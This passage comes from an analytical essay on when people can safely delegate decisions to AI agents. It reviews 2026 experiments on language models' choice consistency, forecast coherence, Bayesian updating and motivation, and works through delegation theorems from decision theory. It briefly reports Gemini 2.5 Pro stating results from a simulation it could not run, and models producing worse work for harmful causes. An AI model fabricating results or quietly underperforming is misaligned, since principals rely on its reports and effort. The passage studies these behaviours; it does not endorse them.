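| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that favoured a over b and b over c also favoured a over c. Eleven of the twelve models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, while random answers would score about 0.5. But Buchanan and Foster removed the bonus for position before calculating the score, so it describes a ranking averaged over both orders. In addition, a third of the comparisons in the open-weight tests were easy because one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk.

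For the second measure, Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between each portfolio and an identical copy. A model scores 1 if it gives the two labels equal probability and 0 if it always gives the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Results in the appendix suggest that this can have economic consequences when the portfolios differ, although Buchanan and Foster say in the main text that it has none, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. Among the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But the models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time when one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had about equal utility.

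The third measure tests whether an irrelevant option matters. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. Unlike the decoys offered to shoppers, it was clearly worse than both of the other options, so no sensible ranking puts it first and a ranking mixture can't explain any effect. If $D$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds between the original two portfolios, the score is

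$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 to a change of about fifteenfold.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays fairly stable while the strength of its preferences does not. If a model picks a over b 99.9% of the time, cutting the odds to a third lowers that only to 99.7%. If it picks a over b 60% of the time, the same change lowers that to 33%, and the ranking reverses. Irrelevant details therefore matter most when a model is nearly indifferent. Such a choice matters little by the model's own utilities, but it may matter a great deal to the principal, whose values may differ from the model's.

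The third-option scores are a poor way to compare models, because they depend on how decisive a model is. A model that answered at random would get a perfect score. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly large gaps between their scores, the third-option result fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The link they report between sensitivity to position and sensitivity to a third option also looks weak, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the worst possible score with identical portfolios and one of the best with a third option.

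### Wording and reasoning

Changing the wording of the question could also change a model's apparent attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were averse to risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\beta$ was 0.0091 with the original wording, but only 0.00015 when the prompt presented the same figures in a compact list. Gemma 4's estimate barely moved.

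Suppose Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a safe portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. With order effects removed, the fitted formula implies that it picks the safe portfolio about 53% of the time with the original wording, and the risky one about 52% of the time with the compact list. These preferences are weak, but many developers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always give the answer with the highest score. With the original wording, the model would then pick whichever portfolio came first, because the average bonus for coming first (0.17) was larger than the preference for the safe portfolio (0.11).

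Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the models still favoured options because of their position. The bonus for coming first rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. Reasoning also made the models more decisive, but the bias grew by a larger factor. Tak and colleagues found that thinking raises models' scores on the axioms. Both results can hold, because a model can apply a consistent rule within each question and still favour one position when the options are close. Models trained to reason at length may also do better than these four.

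### Betting against a model's forecasts

Irrelevant details can affect a model's credences too. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probabilities of stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning by betting against those probabilities. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, then asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 pairs of stock and date, with each question in a separate session.

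Suppose a model gives event $i$ a probability of $p_i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. The bettor stakes $b_i$ on event $i$, where a negative stake is a bet against it. His largest guaranteed profit is

$$\max_b \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

The inner part is his profit in the worst outcome, and he chooses his stakes to make it as large as possible. The limit on total stakes stops him from increasing the profit just by betting more. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly, so the method finds the best Dutch book against these forecasts without anyone having to guess where the inconsistency lies.

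In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a return anywhere in the combined range. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.7833. A bettor trading at these probabilities stakes a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the combined event. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so he keeps a third of the difference in price, about 0.011.

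The guaranteed profit also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any single forecast moves. In the example, the model could make its forecasts coherent by raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model. Someone betting against its forecasts could guarantee an average profit of only 0.2% of the amount staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a guaranteed profit of 19.9%, so on average at least one of its forecasts would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than several newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

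Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but a news headline about the company and an instruction on which forecasting procedure to follow each made them considerably less coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one, she said she had drunk coffee that morning. In another, she said her phone battery was at 70%, and in a third, that she knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant context could increase the guaranteed profit by an order of magnitude. The note about her gut feeling and one expressing optimism had the largest effects.

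The gut feeling probably does so much damage because the same note accompanies every question. It can pull the probabilities of a rise and of no rise both towards 70%, although they should add up to 100%. A user's optimism could conceivably be evidence about the stock, but even then it should raise some probabilities and lower others by the same total. Andrews and Sarkar tested the notes only on GPT-OSS-120B, so we don't know whether the notes affect other models as much.

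Asking all 14 questions in one query almost eliminated the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They tested three rules: two wordings of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of a full set of alternatives should add up to 1, and a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one. When they asked related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

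Consistency within a chat protects the user from a Dutch book, but it doesn't improve the first answer. If an irrelevant remark distorts that answer, later answers may be consistent with the distorted one.

### Updating on evidence

An ideal agent must also revise her credences by Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models do this, using invented proteins so that the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. A model had to identify an unknown protein from eight candidates, choosing experiments and revising its probabilities after each result. The prompt gave the initial probability of each protein and all the information needed to calculate how likely that protein was to produce a given result.

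In a smaller example with four equally probable proteins, one reading was about 29 times as likely to come from a protein called Xylocorein as from one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Xylocorein should rise from 0.25 to 29/30, or 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. Like the models choosing portfolios, it had the right order but the wrong strengths. With reasoning, it gave exactly the right answer.

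The full experiments had similar results. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, with animals as the possible solutions. They compared each model's final probabilities for the animals with those implied by its own estimates of how well each animal fit each answer. Reasoning helped again, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

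When the calculation required a computer simulation, reasoning was no longer enough. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right method, then reported results from a simulation it could not run. It gave a protein called Somatoplexin a probability of 0.847, but the correct figure was about 0.261. Once it could write and run code, it gave 0.266.

So current models can apply Bayes' rule when given a well-defined problem and the tools to solve it. An ideal Bayesian agent must do more, since most decisions don't come with a list of hypotheses and likelihoods. A model might do the protein calculation correctly and still revise its view of a business plan because of the tone of an email.

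### When preferences don't motivate

The delegation theorems also assume that an agent's utilities guide what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the utilities fitted to a language model's choices predict how well it does its work.

The researchers asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving various animals, and adopting various policies, then fitted a Thurstonian scale to each model's choices in each category. Across the 28 combinations of model and category, the scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of these choices were easy, such as saving 60 people rather than one from the same country, but the results are still strong evidence that the models answered such questions in an orderly way.

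Next, the models wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the sponsor's offer.

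| What changed in the prompt | How often the judges preferred the work (ties excluded) |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and the preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instructions show that the models could have done better work. Letting them reason before writing the essays didn't change the result, and outcomes further apart in the ranking had no clearly larger effect. An offer to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than no offer.

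Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way aren't evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. But the models may have given the sponsor's promise little credence. An ideal agent who doubted that the sponsor existed would ignore the offer too, however much she cared about the outcome. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that the promise had some influence, but safety training could produce that reaction whether or not a model believes the promise. A better test would give a model good reason to believe that its work affects the outcome.

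Other preferences may carry over to behaviour more reliably. Zhou and Ackerman cite experiments by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. A principal therefore can't assume that the values she infers from a questionnaire will guide an agent's work, though they may help her predict its advice.

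### The weakest assumptions

Language models most clearly violate the assumption that the same options and evidence always lead to the same choices and credences. Models from several companies do this, and explicit reasoning doesn't reliably fix it. By contrast, all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both, and Filbry and colleagues' models largely stopped breaking Bayes' rule once they had time and tools. The assumption that one utility function guides everything an agent does also looks doubtful, but the evidence against it is weaker because the models may not have believed the sponsor existed.

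The evidence about beliefs also comes from newer models than the evidence about order. Andrews and Sarkar tested several of the strongest models of 2026, using each provider's default reasoning settings, while Buchanan and Foster's main experiment covered mostly smaller or older models without reasoning. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models either. Newer systems may well be less sensitive to the order of a list, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

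It matters whether a principal treats the model or a single conversation as the agent. If she asks all her related questions together, the answers may fit one set of credences. But if her colleagues each ask one question in a separate chat, the answers taken together may be ones that no single ideal agent would give, even though everyone used the same model.

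## When should an ideal principal delegate to an ideal agent?

The theory of delegation assumes that the principal and the agent are both ideal, so neither has these inconsistencies. Delegation can still go badly, because the agent may be badly informed, want something different from what the principal wants, or face problems that she would never have faced herself. In the simplest case, she keeps the decision and only receives some evidence.

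### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

The table illustrates the proof with the surveyor who inspects the boat. It splits each act's expected utility into two parts, one for the case where he reports a fault and one for the case where he doesn't. Each part is the probability of that case multiplied by the act's expected utility in that case.

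| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 28 | 82 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the chooser decides now, she has to take a whole row, and the better row is worth 110. If she waits for the report, she can take the better entry in each column, which gives her 50 + 82 = 132. Taking the best entry in every column can never give less than the best row. In general, if $g(k,j)$ is the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from result $k$,

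$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best after every result. Evidence that can't change her choice therefore neither helps nor harms her.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives this proof and lists its assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not affect the outcome. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, as Costello does in an Abbott and Costello film, uses up the match. The chooser must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then pick the best act, because someone who expects to do the opposite of what the evidence recommends is better off without evidence.

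The theorem also depends on which version of decision theory she uses. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's version, which judges an act partly by what the act is evidence of. Suppose a psychologist has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would also take a visible $1,000. A follower of Jeffrey takes only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. But she turns down a free look inside. After looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and she regards that as a sign that the closed box is empty. Good's theorem doesn't extend to people without exact credences either, according to Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*

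### Trusting someone else's beliefs

If the surveyor shares the chooser's utilities and started from the same credences, letting him decide is as good as reading his report, because he will do whatever she would have done after reading it. But a principal usually doesn't know exactly what an agent believes, what evidence it has, or how well it has used it. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when she should give such an agent "power of attorney", which means letting it make any decision for her using its own credences and her utilities.

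One might expect her to do this only if she would adopt the agent's credences on learning what they are. Philosophers call this condition reflection. But it rules out any agent that is unsure of its own opinions. Someone who learns exactly what such an agent believes knows something that the agent doesn't, so she has reason to go further than it does. Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition, total trust. Write $E_\pi$ for the principal's expectation and $E$ for the agent's, whatever that turns out to be. She totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

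$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E(X) \ge t\big) \ge t$$

It can be proved that when an ideal principal and an ideal agent have the same values, the principal should be willing to delegate every decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts the agent.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two states, a and b, which the principal considers equally likely. The agent's credence in a is 0.8 in state a and 0.1 in state b. The principal can choose between two bets or let the agent choose. One bet wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse. The principal expects to get 0 from either bet. The agent would bet on a in state a, expecting to win 0.6, and on b in state b, expecting to win 0.8. It wins in both states, so the principal expects to get 1 by delegating.

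To check total trust, take a prize worth 10 in state a and nothing in state b. The agent expects 8 in state a and 1 in state b. If the principal learns that the agent expects at least 8, she knows that the state is a and expects 10. If she learns only that it expects at least 1, she has learned nothing and still expects 5. In both cases, her estimate is at least as high as the threshold. The same holds for every other quantity. She doesn't satisfy reflection, however, because on learning that the agent's credence in a is 0.8, she raises her own to 1.

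Suppose instead that the agent's credence in a is 0.2 in state a and 0.8 in state b. The agent now picks the losing bet in both states. Total trust fails too, because the agent expects the prize to be worth 8 only in the state where it is worth nothing.

Half of Dorst and colleagues' proof shows that if total trust fails, the principal should not delegate every decision. In that case, there is a quantity $X$ that she expects to be below $t$ on learning that the agent expects it to be at least $t$. Suppose the choice is between $X$ and a sure payment just under $t$. The agent takes $X$ exactly when its estimate is at least $t$, but on learning that, she would prefer the payment. She therefore expects to do better by taking the payment herself than by delegating.

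The other half is also short if the agent is certain of its own opinions. Such an agent always expects its own choice to do at least as well as any other option. Let $X$ be the payoff of its choice minus the payoff of some fixed option. In every state, the agent's expected value for $X$ is at least 0. A principal who totally trusts the agent must then also expect $X$ to be at least 0, so she can't prefer the fixed option to delegating. The argument is longer for agents that are unsure of their own opinions.

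Trusting an agent's probabilities isn't enough to justify delegating to it. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which the principal shouldn't delegate even though she passes a weaker test of trust, which covers only the agent's probabilities for events, including the probability of one event given another.

| State | Principal's credence | Agent's credences in states 1, 2 and 3 | Gamble pays | Agent expects |
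|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The agent expects a profit in every state, so it will always accept the gamble. The principal expects to lose 0.26 and would refuse. Decisions depend on both probabilities and stakes, so she has to trust the agent's estimates of quantities as well as its probabilities.

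Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. This condition is hard to meet when the agent may face any problem. A doctor can know far more medicine than her patient and still fail it because she judges his finances less accurately than he does.

### When the agent wants something else

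Now suppose that the principal is unsure what the agent wants as well as what it believes. Call a combination of credences and utilities a profile, and write $[\omega]$ for the set of states in which the agent has the profile it has in state $\omega$. Herrmann and colleagues' theorem concerns a principal with utility function $u$ and an agent with utility function $V_\omega$ in state $\omega$. Under four conditions, they hold that she should be willing to hand over every problem in the class if and only if, for every state $\omega$ and all acts $a$ and $b$,

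$$E_\pi\big(u(a) \mid [\omega]\big) > E_\pi\big(u(b) \mid [\omega]\big) \;\Rightarrow\; E_\omega\big(V_\omega(a)\big) > E_\omega\big(V_\omega(b)\big)$$

This condition, posterior agreement, requires that if learning the agent's profile would make the principal prefer a to b, an agent with that profile also prefers a to b. So once she learns the profile, she must also agree with the agent about which of two events is more likely. They needn't agree beforehand. For example, she may want to go to sea but change her mind on learning that a well-informed agent with her values would stay at home.

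The theorem requires these conditions:

- Clarity: the agent is certain of its own credences and utilities.
- Richness: for any two acts and any event, the class also contains the act of doing one if the event happens and the other if it doesn't.
- Constant acts: the principal prefers one consequence to another, and for each of them there is an act that produces it in every state.
- Stochastic choice: an agent that is indifferent between two acts might choose either.

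Clarity excludes the agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 because, in state a, it has a credence of 0.2 that it is in state b, where its credences would be different.

The proof builds a decision problem from any disagreement. Suppose the principal would prefer a to b on learning the agent's profile, but an agent with that profile would choose b. By richness, there are acts a* and b* that amount to a and b respectively if the agent has this profile, and that both amount to some third act c if it doesn't.

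Suppose the agent must choose between a* and b*. If it has the profile, it is certain that it does, so it treats the choice as one between a and b and picks b*. If it has any other profile, the result is c whichever it picks. Delegating therefore gives the principal b when the agent has the profile, although she would rather have a, and gains her nothing otherwise. She would do better to choose a* herself, so she can't be willing to delegate every problem. Stochastic choice rules out the possibility that an indifferent agent always happens to pick the option she prefers. Constant acts make it possible to compare beliefs by offering the same prize on different events.

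Herrmann and colleagues write out only this direction, but the other follows from Good's theorem. Given posterior agreement, the agent always picks an act that the principal would consider best if she knew its profile. Delegating is then as good as learning the profile for free and deciding afterwards, which is never worse than deciding now. Both directions also assume, though Herrmann and colleagues don't state it, that the way an indifferent agent breaks ties doesn't depend on which state is actual. Otherwise, an agent indifferent between a and b could still be useful if it happened to pick b whenever b was better.

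Herrmann and colleagues describe posterior agreement as near-perfect alignment, which fits because even a slight difference will change some choice in a rich class of problems. Suppose a surveyor agrees with the principal about everything except that he values her staying at home at 101, and she values it at 100. If the class includes a gamble that is worth 100.5 to both of them, she would take it over staying at home and he wouldn't. She should therefore refuse to delegate the whole class to him, although she would lose only half a unit from this disagreement. The theorem doesn't distinguish him from a surveyor who is willing to sink the boat. It establishes that if their values differ, he will make the wrong choice for her in some problem, but not how often such problems come up or how much she would lose.

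### Narrower delegation

Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show that delegating a narrower set of decisions can make sense even when the principal and agent disagree. The principal has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The agent shares her values, and its credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, so if she learned that its credence was 0.6, she would be certain of rain, and if she learned that it was 0.4, she would be certain of a dry day.

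| Price of the ticket | Principal alone | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.40 | Buys | Buys |
| $0.40 to $0.60 | Buys if the price is below $0.50 | Buys only if it is going to rain |
| Above $0.60 | Refuses | Refuses |

She should delegate no matter what the price is. At $0.45, for example, she expects to make 5 cents on her own and 27.5 cents through the agent. Yet they don't have posterior agreement. If the price is $0.90 and she learns that the agent's credence is 0.6, she will want to buy, and the agent will refuse. Even then, she does no worse than she would alone, because without the agent she wouldn't buy at $0.90 either.

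The theorem doesn't apply to these tickets because they aren't a rich class. Another ticket might cost $0.90, pay $1 if it rains, and refund the buyer if the agent's credence is 0.4. The principal expects to make 5 cents on it, because she is equally likely to get a refund or make 10 cents. An agent with a credence of 0.6 expects to lose 30 cents and turns it down. If this ticket is on offer, the principal can no longer delegate every decision to the agent.

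Most expertise is limited in this way. Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When the questions are limited, a principal can prefer to use an expert's credences without being willing to adopt them, even if the expert is certain of its own opinions. The rain bet is an example. There, the principal could do better than delegate by having the agent report its credence and then drawing her own conclusions.

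Large differences in values can also be harmless in a single known problem, because they matter only if they change what the agent does. In the choice between the boat and home, she values staying at home at 100. If the surveyor values her staying there at 120, he still keeps her at home after finding a fault, when the boat is worth 56, and sends her to sea after finding none, when it is worth 164. She would make the same decisions herself, so delegating loses none of its value. The same is true if he values her staying at home at anything between 56 and 164.

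### Problems the principal would not have met

A principal must often decide whether to delegate before she knows which problems will come up. She then needs the agent to do better than she would on average, given how likely each problem is, and she can accept some decisions she would have made differently. Classic economic models of delegation also weigh an agent's information against its bias. But Herrmann and colleagues object that these models assume the principal knows how large the bias is, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

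Delegating may also change which problems come up, because the agent may have different abilities and opportunities from the principal. An AI system might know manipulation techniques the principal doesn't, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations she would never have entered. Even an agent she fully trusts may be a bad choice if it faces much worse problems than she would.

Herrmann and colleagues consider gambles that one can accept or reject, where rejecting always pays nothing. A chooser's expected loss, $L$, is the average size of her mistakes, which are accepting a gamble that loses or rejecting one that would have won. If the principal and agent face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no larger than her own. This is because a chooser's average payoff is what a perfectly informed person would make on average, which is the same for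 both, minus the chooser's expected loss.

If the gambles differ, expected loss is misleading, since someone who is only ever offered pennies makes small mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract the expected gain from correct decisions, $G$. Their score is

$$S = L - G$$

A lower score is better, and the principal should delegate if the agent's score on its problems is no higher than her score on hers. Herrmann and colleagues apply this rule to three examples in which Alice, the principal, can open a box and get the amount inside, or let Bob decide. The expected payoffs in the table come from adding up the outcomes they list.

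| Example | Expected payoff: Alice alone | Expected payoff: with Bob | Published score: Alice alone | Published score: with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has a private reason to open or not | 2.00 | 1.92 | −2.00 | −0.92 |
| Bob values money differently and charges $50 | 0.00 | −2.08 | −12.5 | −58.3 |
| Bob has access to more boxes | 0.67 | 1.90 | −0.11 | −1.57 |

In the example with the $50 fee, Alice should delegate according to the score, but she would lose money by doing so.

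### Why the score goes wrong

The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so Alice, deciding on her own, leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the four amounts. His utility for a gain is the square root of the amount, and his utility for a loss is minus the square root of the amount lost. In the paper's outcome table, Alice pays the fee only when Bob opens the box. Each payoff below has a 1 in 12 chance.

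| Bob rules out | Bob's decision | Alice's three possible payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| −$400 | Opens | −$25, $50, $175 |
| $25 | Opens | −$450, $50, $175 |
| $100 | Leaves it shut | $0, $0, $0 |
| $225 | Leaves it shut | $0, $0, $0 |

The payoffs add up to −$25, so Alice loses 25/12 dollars, or about $2.08, on average. Yet the published scores are −700/12 with Bob and −150/12 without him, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate. Their 2026 conference version repeats these figures. An appendix to the longer version gives −400/12 and 750/12 instead, which lead to the same conclusion. The 750/12 figure is wrong because its calculation converts 400/4 into 300/12 instead of 1,200/12.

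The main problem is that this example counts a loss avoided as a gain. Take a gamble that turns out to pay $g$, which is negative if it loses. Accepting it changes the score by $-g$, since a win lowers the score and a loss raises it. Rejecting it changes the score by $+g$, since a missed win raises the score and an avoided loss lowers it. Let $V$ be the chooser's expected payoff and $M$ the expected payoff of accepting every gamble on offer. The gambles she accepts are worth $V$ on average and those she rejects are worth $M - V$, so

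$$S = -V + (M - V) = M - 2V$$

If both sides face the same gambles, $M$ is the same for both, and the side with the lower score has the higher payoff. Here $M$ is −12.5 for Alice alone and −62.5 with Bob, because the fee takes $50 off every amount in the box. Bob's score is −62.5 + 4.2 = −58.3, which is better than Alice's −12.5 mainly because the fee makes his gambles worse.

The problem is obvious if Bob raises his fee. He opens the box half the time, so each extra dollar lowers $M$ by a dollar and $V$ by 50 cents, and the score stays the same. By this measure, Alice should still delegate if Bob charges $1,000 every time he opens the box.

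Herrmann and colleagues' general definition instead counts only accepted winning gambles as gains, but this doesn't solve the problem. The score then equals $-V$ plus the average value of the wins the chooser missed. It comes to 20.8 with Bob and 87.5 for Alice alone, and lower is better, so it still favours delegation. This definition also penalises missed wins twice, which favours reckless agents and can give the wrong answer even when both sides face the same gamble. Suppose a coin toss wins $10 or loses $12. Accepting scores 6 − 5 = 1 and refusing scores 5, although accepting loses a dollar on average.

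The simplest repair is to compare expected payoffs directly. The general claim that a misaligned agent can be worth hiring then still holds, since Alice would gain from delegating to Bob at any fee below about $45.80 per opening. But the example doesn't support Herrmann and colleagues' further claim that Bob's risk aversion protects her. His look into the other box protects her, and his different values cost her money. Taking square roots shrinks the loss of 400 to 20 and the gain of 225 only to 15, so Bob minds the large loss less than she does, relative to the gains. After ruling out $25, he opens the box, although the remaining amounts average −$25 even before the fee. If he shared her values, he would open it only after ruling out the −$400, and hiring him at $50 per opening would be worth about $16.70 to her.

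The score leads to the right decision in the other two examples. In one, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Bob can again rule out one amount. He also gets either a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 for opening the box, with equal chances. Alice should keep the decision, but only by a small margin. The published score for Bob leaves out two of the gains in the outcome table. Including them makes his score −1.83, compared with her −2.

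### What reach adds

In the remaining example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach. Each opens a box if its average content is at least zero.

| Box | Possible contents | Average | Decision | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Bob |
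| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Bob |

Each of them gets one of the available boxes at random. Alice makes (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 on average, and Bob makes (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob, and she could pay him a flat fee of up to about 1.23 per box and still gain.

Alice gains here because the extra boxes are good ones. If boxes 4 and 5 were never worth opening, Bob would average only 0.4, because he would spend two fifths of his time on them. Having more options can therefore make even a perfectly aligned agent a worse choice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice gains by delegating even if Bob is trying to minimise her payoff, provided the worst of his options is better for her than the best of hers. By the same reasoning, an agent with access to disastrous options can do far more harm than one confined to small decisions.

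The problems an agent meets also depend on other people's agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) also treats alignment and capability as separate quantities, but studies several principals whose agents interact. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The coast road is worth 2, and the motorway is worth 6, or 3 if both cars take it and cause congestion. Even if each car has exactly its passenger's preferences, both take the motorway and get 3, because the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does. If one had taken the coast road, the passengers would have averaged 4.

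When decisions are small and frequent, a principal can learn from experience whether an agent is worth delegating to. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of whether to delegate like a choice between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm for such problems usually settled on the better option, most reliably when payoffs didn't vary much. But they accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and they intend their theory mainly for decisions that a principal makes only once or must get right.

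## Does the need for agreement hold when the agent is not ideal?

For an ideal agent, universal delegation requires posterior agreement: on learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal must rank the options as it does. Herrmann and colleagues argue that with real AI systems the challenge "only intensifies". But some non-ideal agents might escape the requirement altogether, depending on which facts about the agent the proof uses. (Suppose throughout that the principal is still ideal.)

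Real systems are less rational than the agents in the theorem, and their beliefs and values are harder to determine. The theorem already covers a principal who is unsure of the agent's beliefs and values, so this opacity doesn't change what universal delegation requires. It only makes it harder for her to find out whether she would agree with the agent. Irrationality, however, could change the requirement.

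### What the proof needs from the agent

The proof turns any disagreement into a choice between two options that differ only where the disagreement arises. Suppose the surveyor would keep the principal at home even after finding no fault, when she would value going to sea at 164 and staying at home at 100. The proof offers him two plans:

- go to sea if he found no fault, and otherwise stay at home;
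- stay at home whatever he found.

If the agent found a fault, the two plans have the same result, and otherwise he picks the second. Delegating is therefore worth 100 to the principal, while choosing the first plan herself has an expected value of 0.5 × 164 + 0.5 × 100 = 132.

The surveyor's rationality matters only where the proof assumes that, having found no fault, he chooses between the plans as he would between the boat and home. An ideal agent must do this because outcomes in states to which it gives zero credence add nothing to expected utility. But an agent can ignore what would have happened in a state it has ruled out even if it has no utilities or its preferences aren't transitive.

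The theorem therefore has a more general version, which Herrmann and colleagues don't state but which their construction proves. Let $K$ be the set of states in which the agent has one particular pattern of choices. Suppose that in $K$ the agent knows it is in $K$ and ignores ruled-out states, and that any randomness in its choices doesn't depend on which state in $K$ is actual. If the principal is willing to hand over every choice between two options in a rich class, then

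$$E_\pi\big(u(a) \mid K\big) > E_\pi\big(u(b) \mid K\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{in } K \text{, the agent always picks } a \text{ from } \{a, b\}$$

### Cycles, gaps and aversion to risk

Suppose that, after finding no fault, the surveyor picks the boat over a cabin in the mountains, the cabin over home, and home over the boat. The principal can accept all three choices only if she values the boat at least as much as the cabin, the cabin at least as much as home, and home at least as much as the boat. She must then value all three equally. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore passes the universal test only if the principal is indifferent among all the options in the cycle.

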